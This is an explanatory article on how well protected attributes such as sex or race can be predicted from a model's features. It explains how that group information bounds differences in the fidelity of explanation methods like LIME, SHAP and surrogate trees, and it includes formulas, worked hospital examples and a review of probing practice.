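# Predicting protected group membership from model features, and what it means for the fairness of explanations

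## Protected attributes, features and explanation error

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that by law or policy should not influence decisions. People who share the same value of a protected attribute form a group. Organisations that use machine learning to make decisions about people often leave protected attributes out of the data, but it may still be possible to predict them well from the remaining data. This affects the decisions and may also affect the explanations people receive for them. Researchers have paid much less attention to the effect on explanations.

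In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) built a public prediction task from the records of 21,139 intensive-care stays. A model receives the measurements from the first 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die before leaving hospital, which happened in 2,797 stays (13.23%). The data cover 17 physiological variables along with characteristics such as height and age. Suppose a hospital deletes the column for sex before training a model on records like these. Because men are taller on average, anyone with the remaining columns can still use height to guess a patient's sex better than chance.

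Suppose also that the model is too complicated for doctors to follow. The hospital gives them a simpler model, a short series of yes-or-no questions, which reproduces the original model's prediction for 95 of every 100 men but only 85 of every 100 women. A doctor who consults the simpler model has a 15% chance of reading reasons for a prediction the original model did not make if the patient is a woman, and a 5% chance if the patient is a man.

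Can one predict a person's group from the features a model receives? If so, does that make explanations of the model less accurate for some groups than for others? It does not have to. If doctors could use the full model as its own explanation, the explanation would match the model perfectly for both sexes, even if height made sex easy to predict. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines both questions on the same data.

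### Features and proxies

Features are the numbers a model uses to compute its prediction. People design some of them by hand. For a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability), Harutyunyan and colleagues computed six statistics for each of 17 variables, including the minimum, the mean and the number of measurements, over seven stretches of the patient's record. This gave 17 × 6 × 7 = 714 engineered features per stay. A neural network learns its own features. The same team gave hourly measurements to an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, which condenses them into a vector whose individual entries have no obvious meaning. The engineered columns and the learned vector are both feature representations, and a learned vector is often called an embedding.

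A proxy is another feature that correlates with the protected attribute, as height does with sex. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the data may achieve little. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists among discriminatory practices the replacement of an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice, which it calls redundant encoding. The best-known form is redlining, where a lender refuses business to whole neighbourhoods and the address stands in for race. Redundant encoding can also be unintentional. For example, months or years of a person's online activity can encode their sexual preference without anyone having recognised that it does. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes, because of redundant encoding.

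Proxies that are weak individually can also be strong together, so checking each feature separately for correlation with sex may miss most of the information about it. The broader term "group information" covers anything in the features that makes it possible to predict group membership better than by chance. To measure it, a researcher keeps the features fixed and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from them. The researcher needs to know each person's sex or race to train the probe, even when the model under study never receives it.

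### Black boxes and the models that explain them

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a predictor a black box when humans cannot understand its reasoning and the outcome gives no clue to the reasons for it. The model may have too many parameters, or its owner may keep it secret. In practice, people also use the term for a model they could inspect but choose not to. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask that an explanation method be "model-agnostic", meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Such a method treats even a plain logistic regression as a black box, although a statistician could read its weights directly.

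*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original model. A local explanation model approximates the black box near one case, so each new case needs a new explanation. A global one approximates the black box over all cases, and people sometimes use it in place of the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a good local match does not guarantee a good global one, since a feature may matter a great deal for one patient but hardly at all across all the hospital's patients, or the reverse.

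Four methods recur in research on explanation quality across groups. The first two are local.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the case and records the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In a flu diagnosis example, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

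SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, divides the difference between the prediction for a case and the average prediction among the features. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. If the average predicted risk of death is 13% and one patient's is 30%, the shares must add up to 17 percentage points, for example +12 for blood pressure, +8 for age and −3 for heart rate. A SHAP explanation that keeps every feature therefore matches the black box's prediction for that patient exactly, but keeping only the largest few shares introduces error.

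A generalized additive model (GAM) is a global method. It predicts with a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, so a doctor can see from the age curve how risk changes with age. To explain a black box with a GAM, an analyst fits the curves to the black box's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes.

A sparse decision tree, also global, sorts each case by a few yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 70? is the blood pressure below 90?) until it reaches a prediction at the end of a branch. The analyst again fits the model to the black box's predictions and keeps the tree shallow enough for a person to follow. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs.

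Balagopalan and colleagues list three reasons why such models may approximate a black box poorly: the explanation model may belong to a different class of model, have different training data, or use fewer features. For example, with patients plotted on a plane, a black box might separate those it labels healthy from those it labels unhealthy with a curved line, while an explanation model of a different class uses a straight one. If most men lie along a stretch where the curve is nearly straight and most women along a stretch where it bends, the straight line will disagree with the black box more often for women, even though neither model uses sex as a feature.

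### Fidelity and the gaps between groups

Fidelity is how closely the explanation model's outputs match the black box's outputs, whatever the true labels are. With a black box $B$, an explanation model $E$ and cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Balagopalan and colleagues write it as

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is a measure of agreement. If $L$ is accuracy, $F$ is the share of cases on which the two models give the same label. As *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* notes, the calculation is that of ordinary accuracy with the black box's prediction in the place of the truth. When a black box wrongly predicts that a patient will survive and the explanation model predicts survival as well, accuracy falls and fidelity rises. High fidelity is thus no sign that either model is right.

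$L$ can also be the mean error, the average of $E(x_i) - B(x_i)$. Because the differences are signed, errors in opposite directions cancel. An explanation model that overestimates the risk by ten points for half the women and underestimates it by ten points for the other half has a mean error of zero for women, even though it is wrong for every woman.

Local explanations also require a choice of where to compare the two models. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic points around the case and computes the root-mean-square error over all of them, which is the typical size of the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. Balagopalan and colleagues compare the models only at the case itself. An explanation can pass their test but fail the stricter one if it matches the model's prediction for the patient but not for points nearby.

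Papers in this field use the word "fidelity" loosely, so readers should check what each one means by it. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) uses it for the change in a model's performance after masking the features that an explanation ranks highest. This is better called faithfulness, which is how well a ranking of features reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the evidence that human annotators marked, so an explanation can be plausible to a doctor even if it has little to do with the model.

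A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups, and Balagopalan and colleagues define two. Write $F_j$ for the fidelity within group $j$ and $G$ for the number of groups. The mean fidelity gap between groups takes every pair of groups, finds the absolute difference in fidelity, and averages over the pairs:

$$\Delta_L^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{k<j} \left| F_k - F_j \right|$$

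The maximum fidelity gap from the average compares the worst-served group with everyone taken together:

$$\Delta_L = \max_j \left( F - F_j \right)$$

Suppose the hospital tests its explanation on 60 men and 40 women. The explanation agrees with the black box on 57 of the men (95%) and 34 of the women (85%), or 91 of the 100 patients overall. The mean gap between groups is 95 − 85 = 10 percentage points. The maximum gap from the average is 91 − 85 = 6 points.

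With two groups and accuracy as the measure, the gap from the average is always smaller than the gap between the groups, because the overall fidelity lies between the two groups' fidelities. It equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the share of cases in the group with higher fidelity, here 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. With more groups, the gap from the average can be the larger one. For example, if three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the cases and have fidelities of 95%, 90% and 80%, the pairwise differences are 5, 10 and 15 points, with a mean of 10. The overall fidelity is 93.5%, so the smallest group falls 13.5 points below it. A published gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition and which measure of agreement it uses.

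### AUROC and its two uses

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, such as counting any predicted probability above 0.5 as a yes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

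Suppose a probe scores six patients by how likely they are to be women. The three women receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The women at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three men, and the woman at 0.4 outscores two of them. The probe therefore orders eight of the nine woman-man pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six patients correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Halving every score would put all six patients below the cut-off but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

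Researchers who study explanations and groups use AUROC in two ways. The first is to score a probe, as above. The positive cases are members of one group, and a value well over 0.5 means that the features contain information about group membership. The second is to score fidelity. The positive cases are those that the black box labels positive, such as patients it predicts will die, and the scores come from the explanation model. Researchers compute this AUROC separately for men and for women, and the difference is the fidelity gap. A probe AUROC of 0.89 is therefore a bad result if the features were meant to hide sex, whereas a fidelity AUROC of 0.89 is fairly good.

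When the black box labels very few people in a group positive, AUROC depends heavily on how the explanation model ranks those few. This weakness matters particularly for fidelity. If the black box flags three of 100 women, and one of the three drops from the top of the explanation model's ranking to the middle, AUROC falls by about 0.17, whereas changing one woman's label moves accuracy by only one percentage point. Gaps in AUROC and gaps in accuracy can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

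### Fairness of the predictions themselves

Fidelity gaps concern how well one model imitates another. The older literature on fairness covers how a model's predictions differ between groups, and two of its definitions often appear in work on explanations. Here, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the true outcome and $A$ is the protected attribute.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group:

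$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions or, for a model that outputs probabilities, the difference between their average predictions. If a hospital's black-box model flags 12 of 60 men and 4 of 40 women as likely to die, the rates are 20% and 10%, and the gap is 10 percentage points.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equality only among the people whose true outcome is positive:

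$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Suppose ten of the men and five of the women later died, and the black box had flagged eight of those men and three of those women. It flagged 80% of the men who died and 60% of the women who died, a gap of 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues had in mind outcomes such as repaying a loan, where a positive prediction benefits the person. In the hospital, the benefit would be the extra attention that a warning brings.

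They preferred their definition for two reasons. Demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. I think the second objection is especially strong in medicine, where death rates may differ between groups for reasons a good model should reflect.

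 Both definitions apply to any predictor, so one can compute them for an explanation model as well as for the black box.

Neither definition covers the quality of explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and argue that the fairness of explanations should be studied in its own right. They focus mainly on the content of explanations. For example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group may both get the loan, while the explanations count debt more heavily against one than the other. A fidelity gap is narrower because it measures only how often the explanation departs from the model, not its content.

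### The set-up of Balagopalan and colleagues

Balagopalan and colleagues used four tabular datasets that are common in fairness research. Each records a yes-or-no outcome and each person's sex or race.

| Dataset | Records | Variables | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute | Share with the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 9 | Income above $50,000 | Sex (2 groups) | 78% |
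| LSAC | 20,427 | 8 | Student passes the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 95% |
| MIMIC | 21,139 | 49 | Patient dies in intensive care | Sex (2 groups) | 88% |
| Recidivism | 6,150 | 6 | Defendant re-offends | Race (2 groups) | 55% |

The shares in the last column are for the test data. LSAC comes from a Law School Admission Council study of bar passage, and the recidivism data come from the news organisation ProPublica. MIMIC is the intensive-care task from the opening example. Its records are from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover 2001 to 2008, according to *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III* (2023). The table follows Balagopalan and colleagues in describing the outcome as death in intensive care, but Harutyunyan and colleagues, who defined the task, counted any death before discharge from hospital. The other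 three datasets are available for download with the code in MLforHealth's *ExplanationsSubpopulations*, but MIMIC requires separate access.

The team split each dataset at random, using half of the records to train the black box, 30% to train the explanation models, 10% for tuning, and the last 10% to test both. The recidivism test set has about 615 people. The LSAC test set has about 2,040 students in five racial groups, of whom only around 100 failed the bar, so figures for the smaller groups are based on few cases.

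The team trained two black boxes on each dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 to 200 units. In LSAC, 95% of students pass, so even a well-tuned black box predicted failure for fewer than 1% of them, and AUROC was unstable from one run to the next. The team therefore repeated records of students who failed until passes and failures were equally common in the black box's training data.

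LIME and SHAP then gave local explanations of each black box, and a GAM and a sparse decision tree gave global ones. LIME used 5,000 synthetic points per case. The local methods used the black box's probabilities, while the global ones used its yes-or-no labels at a cut-off of 0.5.

The team withheld the protected attribute from all of these black boxes and explanation models. In the main comparison of fidelity, they used sex and race only to sort the test cases into groups. Further experiments used these attributes, for example, to balance the groups in the training data, to train fairer black boxes, or to test how well the remaining features predict the group.

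## Theory: how group information in features limits differences in explanation error

Suppose neither the black box $B$ nor the explanation model $E$ receives a patient's sex. Both compute their outputs from the patient's features $x$, so whether they disagree about a patient depends on the features alone. Write $e(x)$ for the error on one case, for example 1 if the two models give different labels and 0 if they give the same one. If the features $X$ have the same distribution among men as among women, then so does the error, and its average is the same for both sexes:

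$$X \perp A \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[e(X) \mid A=0] = \mathbb{E}[e(X) \mid A=1]$$

Balagopalan and colleagues use a version of this independence argument, citing Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

The argument holds for good and bad explanations, and for any training data. Even an explanation model fitted only to men's records would be as accurate for women as for men, because nothing in the features would distinguish women's records from men's. The argument also holds for methods such as LIME that sample random points, as long as the sampling doesn't depend on sex.

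Two groups with equal averages in the population can have different averages in a test set. If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of men and 90% of women, and an auditor tests it on 100 of each, chance alone will often produce a gap of three or four percentage points.

The features must also be jointly independent of sex, not just individually. For example, two blood tests might each come out high for half of the men and half of the women, but the two results always match for women and never match for men. Neither test alone would help predict a patient's sex, but the two together would determine it.

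Explanation errors that do not depend directly on group membership can still be more common in some groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations for people who had received an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. The decisions came from models trained without the protected attributes. The language models made plausible but false statements more often for some groups than for others. The researchers traced this difference to certain feature values that triggered false statements and were more common in some groups. A more accurate language model removed the difference.

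The same study also found differences that the independence argument does not cover. When the prompt disclosed a person's protected attribute, the language models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. The explanation then depends directly on the group, so it may differ between people whose other features are all the same.

### Independence among the true positives only

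Balagopalan and colleagues start from a weaker condition, which requires independence only among people whose true outcome is positive:

$$X \perp A \mid Y=1$$

In the hospital example, these are the patients who died. Under this condition, any model that uses only the features satisfies equal opportunity, so both the black box and its explanation do. The same reasoning applied to $e(x)$ shows that the average explanation error is equal for the men and the women who died.

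The condition does not cover the survivors, who make up about 87% of the intensive-care stays. Suppose the explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of both the men and the women who died, but for 96% of the men who survived and only 86% of the women who survived. If 13% of each sex died, overall fidelity is 95.2% for men and 86.5% for women, a gap of 8.7 points, even though the condition holds exactly.

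Also requiring independence among the survivors would rule out this example, but different death rates could still produce a gap. If fidelity is 70% for patients who died and 95% for those who survived, and 20% of men but 10% of women died, then overall fidelity is 90% for men and 92.5% for women. Only unconditional independence guarantees equal overall fidelity.

### From a probe's AUROC to a limit on the gap

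Real features usually contain some group information, so it is more useful to know how large a gap in explanation error a given amount of information allows. Take the explanation that is wrong about the black box's prediction for 15% of women and 5% of men. Anyone who can run both models can use this gap to build a probe that predicts "woman" when the models disagree about a patient and "man" when they agree.

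The AUROC of this crude probe is easy to compute. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman scores higher if the models disagree about her and agree about him, which happens in 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of pairs. The two tie in 81.5% of pairs, and ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.1425 + 0.4075 = 0.55. In general, a gap of $g$ yields a probe with an AUROC of $(1+g)/2$. The best possible probe must do at least as well, so

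$$g \le 2 \times \text{AUROC}^{*} - 1$$

where $\text{AUROC}^{*}$ is the AUROC of the best possible probe on the same features. If the best possible probe reaches only 0.54, the gap is at most 8 points, which rules out the 10-point gap in the example. If it reaches 0.90, the gap could be as large as 80 points.

A slightly longer derivation also covers errors between 0 and 1, such as the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities. It uses the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, $P_0$ and $P_1$. To find this distance, one takes any set of feature values, compares the share of each group that falls in the set, and looks for the set where the shares differ most. For example, if the most telling set contains 70% of women and 30% of men, the distance is 0.4. The full bound is

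$$\Big| \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[e(X)] \Big| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P_0, P_1) \;\le\; 2 \times \text{AUROC}^{*} - 1$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the patients about whom the models disagree form one such set, so the difference in shares for that set cannot exceed the largest difference for any set. For errors between 0 and 1, the patients whose error exceeds any given threshold also form such a set. The gap in average error is the average of the differences in shares over all thresholds, so it cannot exceed the largest difference either. The right-hand inequality comes from using membership of the set with the largest difference as a probe. If the set contains 70% of women and 30% of men, the probe's AUROC is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70.

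Two papers prove inequalities similar to the left-hand one. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) study models trained on one population and used on another. They bound the difference in average loss between the populations by the maximum loss times the $l_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Madras and colleagues prove that total variation bounds the demographic parity gap of any binary classifier. Replacing the classifier's prediction with the error $e(x)$ gives the bound on the fidelity gap. Neither paper deals with explanations, so the fidelity bound is a short derivation from their results, not a published finding.

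The total variation distance also has an exact meaning for explanations. It is the largest fidelity gap that any pair of models could have on these features, because one can always construct two models that disagree only within the most telling set. A probe's AUROC puts a lower limit on this worst case as well as an upper one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a formula for the AUROC of the best possible detector:

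$$\text{AUROC}^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}^2$$

In general, this is the highest AUROC possible for a given total variation, and the best probe's AUROC may be lower. Solving for the total variation gives the middle column below.

| AUROC of the best possible probe | Worst-case fidelity gap is at least | Worst-case fidelity gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 points | 0 points |
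| 0.54 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 0.70 | 23 points | 40 points |
| 0.90 | 55 points | 80 points |

The bound is useful before anyone has chosen the models. Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells a representation of people's data to companies and cannot control what they train on it. This owner could use the bound to promise that no explanation of any model on those features will have an accuracy gap above 8 points. An auditor who has both models and a test set with each person's sex can measure the gap directly instead.

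When the AUROC is high, the explanation's fidelity often limits the gap more tightly than the AUROC does. In the hospital's test set of 60 men and 40 women, the explanation was wrong for 9 of the 100 patients. Even if all nine had been women, the gap would have been 22.5 points, far below the 80 points that an AUROC of 0.90 allows.

With more than two groups, the bound applies to each pair, using a probe trained to tell those two groups apart. The maximum gap from the average cannot exceed the largest gap between two groups, so it is bounded too.

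### Why a weak probe proves nothing

The upper limit holds only for the best possible probe. Liu (2021), in *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve*, explains that this probe scores each case by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the case's features are in one group than in the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score has a higher AUROC. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for real patients, so researchers have to train a probe on a sample, and its true AUROC cannot exceed the maximum.

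In the blood test example, a logistic regression probe misses all of the group information. It scores patients by a weighted sum of the two results, and every choice of weights gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The fidelity gap can still be as large as possible, even though putting 0.5 into the formula would suggest that there can be no gap. Suppose the black box flags patients with two high results, while its explanation flags patients with at least one. The models agree about every woman, because her results are both high or both low, and disagree about every man, because he has exactly one high result. Fidelity is therefore 100% for women and 0% for men.

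In this example, the black box and the explanation are both weighted sums with a cut-off. A probe of the same type is not flexible enough, because it has to represent the region where the two models disagree, and that region can have a more complicated shape than either model's boundary.

Researchers in domain adaptation have a distance designed for this purpose, the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence. It considers only the regions where two models from a chosen class disagree, rather than all possible sets of feature values. According to *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), half of this divergence is the largest difference between two populations in how often two models of the class disagree. If the populations are men and women, and the class contains both the black box and the explanation, half the divergence is the largest possible fidelity gap. This value can be much smaller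 than the total variation distance when the models are simple.

A probe can also miss group information when only a few cases carry it. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) compared two simulated populations that differed only in that 1% of the second came from a shifted distribution. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell the populations apart. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it classified 4,879 of 10,000 cases from the first population and 4,850 of 10,000 from the second as belonging to the second, which is no better than guessing. At a cut-off of 0.7, it classified 13 and 75 cases that way, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

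Michel and Näf show that, for any classifier, adding up the share of each population that it identifies correctly and subtracting one gives a lower limit on total variation. The lower limits in the table likewise hold for any probe, apart from sampling error. Therefore, if a trained probe has an AUROC of 0.90, some pair of models on those features would have a gap of at least 55 points. An AUROC of 0.54 is only evidence, not proof, that gaps are small, and the evidence is stronger if several flexible probes trained on plenty of data all do equally badly. Madras and colleagues similarly note that in their method, which trains an adversary to predict the group from the features, a weak adversary will lead the data owner to underestimate the possible unfairness.

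### Why the bound does not cover fidelity measured by AUROC

The derivation needs a metric that averages individual patients' errors over a group. Accuracy and mean absolute error qualify, but AUROC does not, because it compares pairs of patients, so each patient's contribution depends on who else is in the group. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that AUROC does not fit their fidelity formula.

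If the features are fully independent of the group, the outputs of the black box and the explanation model have the same joint distribution in both groups, so the fidelity AUROC is also the same. But a small departure from independence can produce a large gap in AUROC when the black box flags few people.

Suppose the black box flags 3% of men and 3% of women, and the features of the other 97% have the same distribution in both groups. The explanation model gives the flagged men its highest scores and the flagged women its lowest. Its fidelity AUROC is 1 for men and 0 for women, the largest gap possible. With a cut-off just below the flagged men's scores, it labels every man correctly and misses only the flagged 3% of women, so the gap in accuracy is 3 percentage points. The best possible probe has an AUROC of only about 0.53, because the features help distinguish a man from a woman only if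 the black box flags at least one of them.

This example is extreme, but milder versions are plausible. On features with a probe AUROC of 0.54, Balagopalan and colleagues measured accuracy gaps of at most 0.6 points but AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points. If their probe was close to the best possible one, the bound would allow accuracy gaps of up to 8 points, well above those they measured. The AUROC gaps do not contradict the bound because it does not apply to them.

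### Why predictable groups need not have unequal explanations

Group information in the features makes a fidelity gap possible but not inevitable. An explanation that matches the model's predictions perfectly has no gap, however well the features predict sex. This is why SHAP showed no gap when Balagopalan and colleagues kept all its features.

An imperfect explanation can also be equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the features include height, which predicts sex, but the explanation is wrong only for patients with an unusual heart rhythm that is equally common in men and women. A probe may predict sex very well from height, yet the explanation is wrong equally often for both sexes. Fidelity differs between groups only if the features that distinguish them are related to the explanation's errors.

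When a model does not receive the protected attribute, a fidelity gap between groups requires both group information in the features and a mismatch between the explanation and the model. An organisation can therefore reduce the gap either by removing group information from the features or by making the explanation more faithful to the model. Popoola and Sheppard list "representation-driven" inequity and mismatch as separate mechanisms behind unequal explanations, which is less accurate for this kind of gap.

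### Fairness preservation

People sometimes use an explanation to judge whether the black box is fair. A patients' association might have no access to the hospital's black box but receive the decision tree that explains it. If the tree flags men and women at similar rates, the association may conclude that the black box does too.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, asked when such a conclusion is justified. They wanted explanations that raise no false alarms about a fair model and do not make an unfair one look harmless. For a fairness measure $M$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, they call group fairness preserved when

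$$\big| M(B) - M(E) \big| \le \epsilon$$

The fairness measure could be demographic parity, equal opportunity or another definition. For local explanations, Dai and colleagues suggest computing it on the synthetic points that a method such as LIME generates around each case. These points have no known true outcomes, so of the measures they consider, only demographic parity can be computed this way.

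Balagopalan and colleagues prove a theorem that links the preservation of demographic parity to explanation error. Write the explanation's output as the black box's output plus a signed error, $E(x) = B(x) + \epsilon(x)$. The average output of the explanation in each group is then the average output of the black box plus the average signed error. Let $\text{DP}$ be the average output in group 1 minus that in group 0. Subtracting one group from the other gives

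$$\text{DP}_E - \text{DP}_B = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon(X) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[\epsilon(X) \mid A=0]$$

Suppose the black box's average predicted risk is 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women, a parity gap of 0.10. The explanation overestimates men's risk by 0.01 on average and underestimates women's by 0.03. Its average predictions are therefore 0.51 for men and 0.37 for women, a parity gap of 0.14. The increase of 0.04 equals the difference between the mean signed errors, 0.01 − (−0.03).

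Balagopalan and colleagues state the theorem for explanation models trained to imitate the black box, but the equation holds for any two models because the signed error is defined as the difference between them. They also tested it on real explanation models and found a correlation of exactly 1 between the two sides of the equation. Since the equation is true by definition, this correlation confirms that their code is correct but does not further support the theorem.

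Equal parity gaps do not guarantee equal fidelity, however, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the black box flags 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The explanation flags the same 50 men. Among the women, it misses 15 whom the black box flags and flags 15 whom the black box does not, so it still flags 40. The parity gap is 10 points for both models, but fidelity is 100% for men and 70% for women. The patients' association would judge the black box's parity gap correctly, while a doctor would get a wrong account of the prediction for 30 of the 100 women.

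Conversely, an explanation can have no fidelity gap and still hide the black box's parity gap, as an example from Dai and colleagues shows. Their black box receives each person's group and predicts a positive outcome when a feature exceeds 6 in group 0 or 5 in group 1. If the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both groups, the black box gives positive predictions to 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a parity gap of 10 points. An explanation with a single threshold of 5.5 gives positive predictions to 45% of each group, so it shows no parity gap. It is wrong for 5% of each group, so there is no fidelity gap either.

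When one group is larger, the explanation's single threshold tends to move towards that group's threshold. In a version where group 0 made up 27% of the population, Dai and colleagues found that LIME's boundary was much closer to 5, the threshold for group 1. With the evenly spread feature, a boundary at exactly 5 would make the explanation perfect for group 1 and wrong for 10% of group 0. The independence argument does not rule out this difference in error, because the black box's inputs include the group itself.

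High fidelity in both groups approximately preserves demographic parity. When both models output labels, the mean signed error in a group cannot exceed the share of cases on which the models disagree, so the parity gap can change by at most the sum of the two groups' error rates. In the single-threshold example, the error rate is 5% in each group, and the gap changes by the full 10 points this bound allows.

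Explanations can differ in fidelity between groups even when the black box's predictions are fair. *Fairness and Explainability* illustrates this with a hiring model that selects the same share of each group, but whose explanations are generally better for one group. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that unequal fidelity can lead people to trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others.

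Dai and colleagues also tried to make LIME preserve fairness. LIME's usual objective rewards fidelity and simplicity, and they added a penalty for any difference in demographic parity between the explanation and the black box. They tested it on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about re-offending, and called the results promising, though they offered the method as a way to start a discussion. Since signed errors can cancel, an explanation can avoid the penalty entirely while being much less accurate for one group, so anyone who uses such a penalty should also measure fidelity separately for each group.

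## Probing studies: how well group membership can be predicted

The largest fidelity gap that a set of features allows depends on how well the best possible probe can predict the group. Researchers can't train that probe, so they train ordinary ones. Their results depend on how they split the data, what kind of probe they choose and how they score it.

### How researchers run a probe

Suppose a hospital's neural network turns each patient's record into a vector of 200 numbers and uses that vector to predict the patient's risk of death. An analyst wants to know whether patients' sex can be predicted from these vectors. The analyst freezes the network's weights, runs every record through it, and stores each vector with the patient's recorded sex. The analyst then trains an ordinary classifier, called a probe, to predict sex from the vectors.

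The analyst then sets aside some of the data to test the probe. All records from one person must go on the same side of the split. If one woman's scans were on both sides, a probe could match her new scan to an old one and copy the label, so it could score high even if it could not tell the sex of anyone new. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) took repeated brain scans of the same people, turned each scan into a vector with a frozen network called AnatCL, and looked for the most similar vector among all the other scans. The closest match came from the same person for 99% of scans in a dataset of 69 people and 92% in a dataset of 150 people.

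It is best to train at least two probes: a linear one, usually a logistic regression, and a non-linear one, which can also pick up combinations of features. The non-linear probe is often a random forest or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. The analyst tunes the probes' settings on data separate from the training and test sets, so that the test data stay unused until the end.

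The analyst should report the result, an AUROC or a balanced accuracy, with a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. When people have several records each, the analyst should draw people rather than records, because ten scans of one man provide less information about men in general than one scan each of ten men.

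Finally, the analyst repeats the test separately for patients who died and patients who survived. Features can contain group information because outcomes differ between groups. If 20% of men and 10% of women die, and the features reveal who will die but nothing else, a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.55 for sex. Within each outcome class, the AUROC would fall to 0.5. A score that stays high in both classes means the features differ between men and women for other reasons too.

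### Unequal groups, probe capacity and control tasks

Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of patients are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of men and the share of women that the probe classifies correctly. This probe classifies 100% of men and 0% of women correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is also 0.5, because it gives everyone the same score.

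Neither measure solves the problem of small samples. The AUROC of a useless probe will usually fall between about 0.46 and 0.54 on a test set of 500 women and 500 men, but between about 0.37 and 0.63 on one of 20 women and 980 men. A probe for a small racial group can therefore look informative or uninformative by chance.

The choice of probe can matter even more. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained several kinds of probe on the features of six published models. On the features of one of them, MedCLIP, a linear probe predicted patients' sex with an AUROC of only 0.59, while an MLP reached 0.94. An analyst who treated the linear probe as the best possible one would have calculated from the bound that the largest fidelity gap was 18 points. The MLP's score implies that some pair of models on these features would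 have a gap of at least 65 points.

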